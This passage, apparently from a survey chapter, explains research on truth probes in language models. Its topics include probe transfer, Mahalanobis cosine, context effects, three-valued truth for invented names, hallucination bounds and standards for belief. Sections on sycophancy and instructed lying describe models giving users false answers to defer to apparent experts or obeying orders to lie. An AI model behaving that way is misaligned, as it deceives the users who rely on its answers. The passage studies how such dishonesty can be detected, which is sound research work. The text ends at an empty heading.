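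The score of 0.28 is below chance because the reversed labels had taught the probe to score false statements above true ones, and it tended to do the same with ordinary claims. Swapping the labels would turn 0.28 into 0.72. The ordinary truth probes scored 0.55 on the set with reversed labels. A probe that tracked plain truth whatever the prompt would score close to 0 there, because every true statement in the set counts as a lie, and one that tracked what the user expects would score close to 1.

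### Why a failed transfer leaves a shared direction possible

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may mix something general with something specific to the topic. Suppose hidden states consist of two numbers. True statements of fact give (1, 2) and false ones give (−1, −2), while honest answers to the expert give (1, −0.5) and sycophantic ones give (−1, 0.5). A probe trained on the facts learns the direction (1, 2). It gives the honest answers a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0, and the sycophantic ones also score 0, so it can't tell them apart. The direction (1, 0) separates both sets, giving 1 to true statements and honest answers and −1 to false statements and sycophantic answers. Training on both sets together can find such a direction, as it did for affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

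The joint probe could work even without a shared representation, so its success is only limited evidence for one. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, and that truth changes only the first in statements of fact, while honesty changes only the second in answers to the expert. The direction (1, 1) would separate true from false statements and honest from dishonest answers, even though the two differences have nothing in common. A better test would be to train the probe on many kinds of lie and try it on a kind it has never seen. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

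The joint probe cannot be a detector of plain truth either. It has to rank true statements above false ones in most of the sets, but false ones above true ones after the instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A weighted sum of a statement's truth and the type of prompt cannot do that, for the same reason that a weighted sum cannot turn "mine" and "yours" into black and white discs. The model's states must therefore already encode the combination of truth and prompt type.

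To find out how much the kinds of truth have in common, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each worked well on every set. After they also removed the directions that only some sets share, new probes still did well on their own set but mostly did no better than chance on the others.

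In a further experiment, Ying and colleagues erased everything a weighted sum could use to detect one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind, but they now transferred to some kinds and failed on others. So even near-perfect transfer between two kinds of truth doesn't mean they share a single direction. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions of every degree of generality coexist, which they call a spectrum.

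### When two different probes give the same answers

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This can mislead, because hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, which records how much the states vary in each direction:

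cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb)).

For example, let the probes be a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. Suppose the two numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01. The numerator becomes 1 × 1 + 0.01 × (3 × −3) = 0.91 and the denominator becomes 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.09, so the weighted cosine is about 0.83. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second number, which barely changes from one state to the next, so they rank most states in much the same way. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

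Ying and colleagues predict how well a probe will do on a new dataset by computing the weighted cosine between that probe and one trained on the new dataset. A linear fit using the weighted cosine explains 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains why the line is so straight. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the classes are equally large and the scores follow a bell curve, then AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the new set's own probe separates that set's classes very well, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²).

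| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Both quantities level off as s grows, so a plot of one against the other is nearly a straight line until close to the top. The same relation held for probes that classify gender and for other language tasks, with an R² of at least 0.93 each time, so it is a general property of probes and not specific to truth. It also can't be used to anticipate an unfamiliar kind of lie, because computing the weighted cosine requires labelled examples of that lie. The relation is much weaker (R² = 0.79) if the new set's probe is a difference of means, the kind that Marks and Tegmark preferred.

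### Before and after chat training

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their *base* versions, which have learned only to continue text. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also less alike after chat training. The same was true in two pairs of Qwen models, but only when the researchers constrained the size of the probes' weights much more strongly.

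Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Chat training changes many things at once, so comparing the two kinds of model can't establish that the shift is the cause. Nobody has shown that undoing the shift makes a model less sycophantic.

### Is the switched answer a lie?

Calling (D) a lie assumes that the model still treats (A) as correct after an apparent expert has disagreed. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy mostly consists of giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence. They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on questions that the models normally answered correctly, and attributed a wrong answer to various sources. An expert or a reference work changed the models' answers far more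 often than the user's own opinion did. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that switched usually followed the more credible source.

Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader would see their answers, but this made little difference to how much the models deferred to the user. If the models were only trying to please the user, they should have deferred less. Models that resisted the user also tended to resist good evidence. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27%, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. In smaller models whose weights are public, removing a few weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

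If this account is right, ordinary truth probes may score low on sycophantic answers because they have nothing to separate. A model that has revised its estimate gives the answer it now treats as correct in both halves of each pair. The account also fits the finding that Llama switched more often when it was less confident. But probes trained on the sycophancy set scored above 0.95 on new examples from it, so the hidden states do differ. They may preserve the information that (D) is false, or only that the user's suggestion clashes with the answer the model would otherwise have given. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), the hidden states of models that reason in writing also predicted how strongly the models leaned towards the user's wrong answer, but the strength of that leaning could also vary in a model that was revising its estimate.

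### A direction that researchers can read but the model may not use

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B along their directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they subtracted the log-probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. If the correct answer had been twice as probable as the wrong one, the first change would make it about 2.10 times as probable and the second about 1.86 times. Changes this small seldom affect which answer is more probable.

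The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but it raised the wrong answer's more. Most of the directions for a single kind of truth lowered the wrong answer's probability and barely changed the correct answer's.

Whether the general direction represents truth depends on the definition used. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction only by what a probe can read from it, so the general direction qualifies. Harding's conditions also require the model to use the information for its task. The direction has not so far met that requirement, because pushing the model towards "true" along it made the model slightly worse at preferring true answers. Ying and colleagues suggest this may be because the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and only those affect the output.

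However, the experiment was a narrow test. It used only factual questions, and the general direction also reflects sycophancy, which has no bearing on such questions. Steering along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. To find out whether the model uses the general direction to judge answers under pressure, researchers would have to steer along that direction while a user presses for a wrong answer.

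### Layers, instructions and harder questions

Ying and colleagues took their main results from one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four smaller models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities got negated ones backwards in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well in the middle layers. The reversal that Levinstein and Herrmann found may therefore depend partly on the layer. Bürger and colleagues' two directions were about equally important at layer 12, which they had studied, but the direction unaffected by negation became dominant in later layers.

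Difficulty also affected transfer. Probes trained on simple sentences did badly on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Training on lists of two cities didn't help. That probe scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. The sycophancy set consists of exam questions, many of which need calculation, so part of the failed transfer may be due to difficulty. A test on the same questions without the expert would show how much. But difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap between base and chat models, because both had to answer the same kind of questions.

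Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. This measurement uses the ordinary cosine, so it doesn't on its own show that the probes disagree. The transfer tests are better evidence that they do, and these showed sharp drops at some layers. But asking the question also helped probes trained on arithmetic to recognise true sentences about cities. An instruction can therefore change truth directions while making them more alike across tasks.

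### What the preceding text does to a truth probe

A probe should be somewhat sensitive to context, since earlier text can make a sentence more or less likely to be true. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), probes responded to relevant premises as they should. One probe for Llama2-7b gave answers to school science questions a probability of about 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after premises that supported them and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them. But unrelated premises shifted its output by about 90% as much as relevant ones, and strings of random characters shifted it slightly more than relevant premises did. Training the probe on examples with premises cut both figures to between 50% and 60%.

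Schouten and colleagues then moved the hidden states of the premises away from "true" in Llama2-13b. This lowered the probability that the probe assigned to conclusions that followed from them by up to about ten percentage points. Later states therefore depend on where a premise lies along the direction. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction, though the effect was measured with another probe reading, not the model's answer. Schouten and colleagues also found that instruction training made one model more inclined to accept premises as true, even against its own assessment. That fits the idea that sycophantic models trust what they are told too readily.

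In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) report that truth directions change more when the context contradicts what the model has learned. For each statement, they subtract the hidden state for a false verdict from the state for a true one, with and without context, and measure the angle between the two resulting vectors. But swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors and leave the angle the same. The angle may therefore measure how context affects the difference between supporting and rejecting a statement, whether or not the statement is true.

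In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used basic yes-or-no questions to find a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a few examples, false answers scored higher than true ones along that direction. They then trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by the facts, and this probe still classified answers correctly under that prompt.

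This probe and the joint probe of Ying and colleagues use opposite labels for much the same situation, in which someone asks the model for falsehoods. Each probe worked in its own model. Hidden states may therefore encode both whether an answer is true and whether it fits the instruction, and the researchers' labels determine which one a probe finds.

Even the improved probe failed in longer conversations. After a conversation in which the model's side made spiritual claims about chakras and finally declared itself a god, the probe scored false answers about those topics as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. Replaying a conversation written by another model was enough to cause the reversal. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, its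 states switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories with similar content had much less effect.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the states follow the role the model is playing, and doubt that its beliefs have changed. Shapira and colleagues would also expect the states to change, but in response to evidence. The switching in the argument fits role-play better, because both speakers had the same evidence. Updating on evidence more easily explains why the models defer more to credible sources. A user's biography may prompt both role-play and updating, because it offers evidence and casts the model as someone who defers to experts.

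Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, looked for reversals while a model processes a single prompt. They told Llama-3.1-8B to agree with the user, then gave it a statement and a wrong opinion about it. In the early and middle layers, true and false statements separated along nearly the same direction as when the model was answering honestly. The direction began to turn at about layer 9, and by the late layers it was almost opposite to the honest one. The model seems to work out the truth before it prepares the false answer. The same turn occurred when the model had to describe left and right from another person's position, so it isn't specific to lying.

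The late reversal may reflect only the word the model is about to output, since Yang and colleagues kept only the cases where the model had obeyed. They also copied the outputs of a few attention components from runs where the model was told to lie into honest runs. The answers and the direction shifted together, which they take as evidence that the two shifts share a cause, but not as proof that the reversal produces the lie.

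Their results differ from the near-chance scores on the sycophancy set, but the experiments measure different things. Yang and colleagues classify statements that the user asks about when the model has been explicitly ordered to agree, while Ying and colleagues classify answers that the model has just given without such an order. If the direction also turns across layers in spontaneous sycophancy, an honest probe would score near chance at a layer where the direction is halfway through the turn. Tracking the direction through every layer would test this. It might not settle whether the model was lying, because a model that sincerely revises its answer might also represent the old one first.

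## A statement about something that does not exist

"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is a fluent English sentence, but neither place exists. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses these invented names to test how models process statements about things they can't have learned about. Unlike the name "Peano", which can be traced back to a man, "Staakess" can be traced back only to a program that generates names.

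"Admissible" again applies to propositions. We can ask whether a proposition is left open or ruled out by the facts about the world, or by only what a model has learned. For sentences like this one, the two answers can differ.

### False, or neither true nor false

Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" means that France has exactly one king and that he is bald. France has no king, so the sentence is false. Russell treated ordinary names as abbreviated descriptions, so on his view the Staakess sentence means roughly that there is exactly one city called Staakess and that it is in Marbate, which is also false.

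Frege held that a sentence gets its truth value from the referents of its parts. If a name has a sense but no referent, a sentence that uses it can still express a thought, but the sentence is neither true nor false. Strawson argued similarly in 1950 that someone who calls the King of France bald presupposes that there is a king, and that if there isn't one, the question of whether the statement is true or false doesn't arise.

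The two views also treat negated sentences differently.

| Sentence | Russell | Frege and Strawson |
|---|---|---|
| Staakess is in Marbate | False | Neither |
| Staakess is not in Marbate | True if it denies the whole claim, false if it says that Staakess exists and is elsewhere | Neither |
| There is no city called Staakess | True | True |

On Russell's view, the first sentence has an ordinary truth set, which contains the worlds where exactly one city is called Staakess and it is in Marbate. On the other view, there is a third group of worlds, including the actual one, where the sentence is neither true nor false because the city doesn't exist.

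"Frodo carried the Ring" also contains a name without a bearer, yet most readers of Tolkien would call it true. They presumably take it as short for "In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo carried the Ring", which is true because of what Tolkien wrote. Anyone can check this in the book, and can also see there that "Frodo sold the Ring" is false by the same reading.

A fabricated citation cites a work that does not exist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong answers. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". That answer is false on every view, since Kalai exists and his dissertation has another title. The problem of empty names would arise if ChatGPT went on to describe what "Boosting, Online Algorithms" proves, because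 no such dissertation exists.

Putting "According to ChatGPT" in front of the description, as one does with the novel, would make the description true whatever ChatGPT printed, so no citation could ever be wrong. The description also doesn't become true just because the invented dissertation fits the rest of the answer. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) quotes Russell's remark that a novel may be self-consistent without being true.

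### Support for a statement and for its negation

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "true" and "false" relative to K, the knowledge a model has acquired in training. For a statement φ and its negation ¬φ, they set two thresholds, ζ and ξ:

- φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is false for the model if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ.
- φ is neither if both values fall below their thresholds.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. With invented values, the verdicts might be as follows.

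| Statement | Support for it | Support for its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | 0.95 | 0.02 | True |
| Riga is in Estonia | 0.03 | 0.90 | False |
| Staakess is in Marbate | 0.05 | 0.10 | Neither |

The ordinary probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, but the two values in each row don't. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intend this difference, and they need it. Someone who has never heard of Bissau and knows only that there are about 200 countries should give "Bissau is in Congo" a probability of about 0.5%, and its negation 99.5%. With ordinary probabilities, the statement would count as false, although the person knows nothing about Bissau. So P has to measure something like the amount of evidence on each side, and the definitions don't specify how to measure that.

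A lack of support is also different from a lack of a referent.

| Statement | Does the name have a referent? | Support in the model | Verdict by thresholds | Frege and Strawson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | Yes | Strong | True | True |
| A true statement about a village missing from the training text | Yes | None | Neither | True |
| Staakess is in Marbate | No | None | Neither | Neither |
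| Frodo carried the Ring | No | Strong | True | Neither, if taken as plain fact |

The model may be unable to tell the village from Staakess. To conclude that Staakess doesn't exist, it would need something like a complete list of cities. Sometimes a model can have strong evidence that something doesn't exist. For example, many texts report that France abolished its monarchy, which supports the claim that there is no King of France.

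### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad looked for the third verdict in hidden states using 22,655 statements they wrote about where cities are, which illnesses drugs treat and what words mean. About half contain "not". Some use invented names, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". To invent names, they counted which groups of letters follow which in real names, then generated new ones with the same patterns. Of 500 city names generated this way, 310 were missing from a geographical database. They searched for these on Google and dropped any within a letter or two of a real city's name, which left 219.

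They argue that earlier two-way truth probes rest on mistaken assumptions. Treating truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one axis leaves no place for statements the model has no information about. Researchers also assume that their labels match what the model has learned, but a model that never came across Bissau has no reason to treat "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false. Most of these probes also read only the last token, though the relevant information may be clearer earlier in the sentence.

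Their own probe, sAwMIL, uses the hidden states at every token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" makes the sentence true or false, so the researchers use one classifier to pick out the most informative tokens and train a second on those in the final part of the sentence. They do this separately for "true", "false" and "neither", then combine the scores. They also use *conformal prediction* to set a threshold for each label from held-out statements. At their chosen setting, the labels that pass include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, if new statements resemble the held-out ones. The probe abstains unless exactly one label passes.

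The team tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they let several two-way probes abstain and counted each abstention as "neither". These probes often classified statements about invented cities as true or false with high confidence. sAwMIL did better. In 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, it also beat a three-way probe trained only on the last token.

The hidden states therefore distinguish these invented statements from the others, but the probe may be detecting unfamiliar strings of letters, because both names in each invented statement are made up. True statements about obscure villages would better test whether it detects a lack of support. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using more natural examples, such as facts newer than the model.

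The probe also has the problem with labels. It learns "true" and "false" from databases, and half of the cities are a random selection that may include ones the model doesn't know. The 90% guarantee applies to matching the database's label, which may differ from what the model has learned.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites, because the probe's directions for "true" and "false" weren't opposite. But adding a third class can produce this result by itself. Suppose true statements give the hidden state (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 1). Truth and falsehood are exact opposites here, but the direction that best separates the true state from the other two is (1, −1), which is at right angles to the best direction for the false state, (−1, −1).

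The team moved the hidden state just before the end of a sentence along a truth direction. This affected the probabilities of the correct ending and a random ending differently. The difference was about 0.44 standard deviations with sAwMIL's direction, 0.41 with the direction of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.16 with a difference of means. The experiment tested only truth directions, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information that marks a statement as "neither".

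### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for information of this kind that affects whether a model answers a question. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a *feature*, and its coefficient in the sum measures how active it is.

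Researchers tested Gemma 2 2B on the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Across all four types, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, the known-name feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and the unknown-name feature to "20 Angry Men".

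The team then altered these features in the chat version of the model. Raising the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. When the team edited the weights so that no component could write to that feature's direction, the model declined far less often. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer after the team raised the known-name feature. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

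Part of the explanation is that the components that carry facts from a name to the end of the question draw more on known names than on unknown ones. Raising the unknown-name feature made them draw less on the name. This suggests that if a name is familiar enough to activate the known-name feature, but the model has no birth date stored for it, the model may invent a date that fits the question.

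These features track what the model can recall rather than what exists. Ferrando and colleagues took their names from Wikidata, a public database, so the unknown names mostly belonged to real people and things. The unknown-name features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. Consistent with this, *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave much the same way with nonexistent concepts as with rare real ones.

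Models may differ in how they respond to a name they don't recognise. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well models recognise people and other entities, and found that some models often answered "unknown" for little-known names, while others always wrote a confident biography.

Later work casts doubt on whether models ordinarily rely on the features that Ferrando and colleagues found. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the strong effect of steering with the unknown-name feature. But the original team had added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, which pushes the feature far beyond its usual values. When Che and Li kept the feature within its natural range, the model declined to answer hardly more often than it did without steering.

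They also copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one. Like Marks and Tegmark, they measured how much of the natural gap in behaviour this closed. Both published features closed only a small fraction of that gap. A separate refusal direction did have an effect at natural values, so the method can detect such an effect.

Che and Li also tested the difference between the average states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the "unknown" value had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one. In Gemma, the reverse was true. They also cite a replication on a Qwen model, in which raising one feature did not improve calibration, but disabling several increased hallucination. So the model may depend on a group of features more than on any single one.

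*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a similar gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. From the fifth layer on, one direction in the model's activations perfectly separated fake names from real ones, but steering along it barely changed the model's behaviour. The direction that did make the model decline to answer was nearly perpendicular to the first, with cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. A model can therefore clearly encode that a name is unfamiliar and still invent an answer.

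### Why training produces invented answers

Kalai and colleagues explain invented answers statistically, without examining hidden states. They divide plausible strings into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and compare printing text with the simpler task of sorting strings into these two sets. In the sorting task, half the strings are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any model can do the sorting if one accepts exactly those strings to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. They prove that

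error rate in printing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here, δ is the difference between how often the model prints accepted strings and how often they appear in the training text. Ordinary training on text tends to keep δ small.

The proof adds up the two ways sorting can fail. If the sorter accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors it accepts is therefore no greater than the chance that the model prints one of them. If the sorter rejects a share r of the training text, the model must print rejected strings with a probability of at least r − δ. Each rejected string has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and errors must account for the rest.

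For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is almost the same, at 364/365.

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the minimum error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in training. Suppose 20% of the statements about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears just once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthdays haven't appeared at all. The model can only guess these, so we should expect it to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first round of training.

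The exact theorem subtracts δ, then 2/364 to account for the number of wrong dates, and then (35 + 6 ln N)/√N to account for chance, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with a million.

A model can still avoid inventing answers, because "I don't know" counts as valid, much as a refusal counted as sound for Alice's question. But a model that always printed it would be a bad model of its training text. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing that survives later training to the way tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They suggest stating a confidence target in each question. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so answering raises the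 expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

This theory doesn't distinguish a false statement about a real thing from a statement about nothing. The general theorem holds for any division of plausible strings, so the set of errors, E, can contain both a wrong birthday for Kalai and any birthday for Wilson Brown. Frege and Strawson would call the first statement false and the second neither true nor false.

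The theorem about rare facts doesn't cover Wilson Brown, because it assumes that every question has one correct answer besides "I don't know". The best reply to a question about him is that there is no such player, which tells the user more than "I don't know". Fiction causes a different problem, since "Frodo carried the Ring" belongs in a conversation about Tolkien but not in a history of Europe.

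### Does each proposition need its own place?

*Language Without Propositions* argues that models hallucinate mainly because nothing inside them represents a single proposition. The essay defines such a representation as a separate unit that has a truth value, can be found and changed independently of the others, and is linked to the facts by something such as training or a database. Current models spread their facts over many shared numbers. In one experiment the essay cites, correcting a model's answer about the capital of Namibia made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia.

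The essay's suggested remedy, meant as an ideal to guide research, is to give each basic proposition something close to its own direction in state space, at right angles to the others. A strict version would fail because a space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and an encyclopedia contains far more facts than that.

The experiment on capitals shows that facts can interfere with one another, but the model may still represent them. Othello-GPT also spreads its representation of each square of the board over many numbers, yet researchers can change the representation of one square and predict the effect. The essay's requirement of independence may also be too strict for people, whose beliefs often change together.

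Separate units wouldn't stop invented answers either. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues applies to any model trained to match a body of text, however it stores what it learns, so such a model with one unit per proposition would still have to guess the birthdays it had never encountered. *Language Without Propositions* accepts that representing truth is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding hallucination. A model with separate units could at least detect that it had none for "Staakess is in Marbate", but it would also have none for a true sentence about a village its training text never mentioned.

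## A probe study judged against four standards for belief

If a probe gives "Lyon is in France" a score of 0.95, the score might measure the model's confidence that Lyon is in France, or it might measure how often people say so. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four standards that an internal state should meet to be called a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tests language models against all four and concludes that, on some standard philosophical accounts, models can have beliefs.

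"Admissible" again describes hidden states that prompts can produce.

### Why look for beliefs inside a model?

Decision theorists usually measure beliefs through choices. One method asks a person for a *credence*, a degree of belief x between 0 and 1, and pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone whose real credence is 0.8 can expect to earn 84 cents by announcing 0.8 but only 80 cents by announcing 1, so they have a reason to be honest. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and that it is unclear whether it would care about it.

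Researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They accept that many theories of belief don't require such a tag, but they recommend looking for one because there is less behavioural evidence about models than about people.

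### The four standards

*Accuracy* requires that the beliefs a probe reads be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain its success, and false beliefs about capitals wouldn't explain correct answers about capitals. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on much of the Internet.

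Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes most of economics and philosophy. On settled questions, truth usually coincides with common belief, so the two are still hard to distinguish.

*Coherence* means that the beliefs should fit together. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in "Lyon is in France" and 0.5 in "Lyon is not in France". Exactly one of these statements is true, so the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. A person with these credences would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Lyon is in France, and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it isn't. The tickets would cost $1.30 together and exactly one would pay out, so the person would lose 30 cents either way.

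Incoherent credences are also less accurate than they could be. Let the penalty for a credence be the square of its distance from 1 if the sentence is true, or from 0 if it is false. Lowering both credences by 0.15 makes them add up to 1 and reduces the total penalty, whichever sentence is true.

| Credence in the statement | Credence in its negation | Penalty if Lyon is in France | Penalty if it isn't |
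|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.290 | 0.890 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

Herrmann and Levinstein also want the readings to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased and to cover combinations of sentences. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same credence as "The dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences that it is even and that it is odd should still add up to 1. But coherence alone is a weak test, as the probes trained without labels showed.

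*Uniformity* means that the same rule for reading beliefs should work across subjects. If a direction marked truth for cities and falsehood for numbers, researchers would need a different rule for each subject and would have none for a new one. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement. In their example, a model interviews job applicants, and an employer who wants to check its reasons for a recommendation would need to read its beliefs about people whose real abilities nobody yet knows. A model that tracked truth differently in every subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single internal representation of them.

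*Use* means that the representation should help determine the output in the way a belief would. Harding has a similar condition of the same name, but use is harder to test for belief than for grammar, because the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, an honest adviser and a liar both do better with true beliefs, but the same belief can lead them to give different advice.

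A representation can meet each standard more or less fully, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

### What the study found

Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes on models' hidden states and on the outputs of individual *attention heads*, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer.

| Standard | What Mendozza and Søgaard report |
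|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models are strongly sensitive to truth |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changes behaviour |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training on varied data gives truth directions that are consistent across subjects |

They found the results for single heads encouraging. A head contributes only a small part of the hidden state, so finding truth there would narrow down where the model computes it. But a large model has many heads, and some will score well by chance. If a model had 1,024 heads that carried no information about truth, and researchers tested an independent probe for each on 100 statements, the best probe would typically score about 66%. Researchers who choose a head for its score therefore have to test it again on new statements.

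The result on use goes further than the finding of Ying and colleagues, whose general truth direction barely affected which answers a model preferred. But evidence of use depends on whether the behaviour changes as it would if the belief had changed. Herrmann and Levinstein use the example "umbrellas help keep people dry". If pushing a model's representation of that sentence towards "false" made the model stop recommending umbrellas for rain but still recommend raincoats, that would be good evidence of use. If the model gave worse advice about everything, that would suggest the intervention had only damaged it.

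For uniformity, as with sycophantic answers, success on a subject left out of the training would be better evidence of a shared representation.

### Is moderate coherence enough?

Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on. A probe is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true. Calibration doesn't guarantee that a probe's scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Testing on other datasets measures coherence if the datasets differ in wording or logical form, but it is closer to a test of uniformity if they differ in subject.

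Low coherence can also come from the probe. Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one of which reverses for negated sentences. A probe that mixed them could give 0.8 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation even if the model handled both correctly. A moderate coherence score therefore reflects both the model and the probe, and a better probe might raise it.

We shouldn't require perfect coherence, since people don't have it either. But Herrmann and Levinstein also cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that beliefs must form a largely coherent system to count as beliefs. An average score may not show whether they do. For example, suppose two models assign credences to 100 statements and their negations. In the first model, the credences in every pair add up to 1.1. In the second, they add up to 1 in 90 pairs and to 2 in the other ten. Both models average 1.1, but the second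 is certain of both the statement and its negation in ten pairs.

Moderate coherence of the first kind seems compatible with belief, because small errors leave it clear which sentence the model favours. Incoherence of the second kind would make it hard to say what the model believed about those ten subjects. In either case, a researcher who wants to know whether a model believes a claim should also probe the claim's negation and a few paraphrases.

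### Implanting false facts

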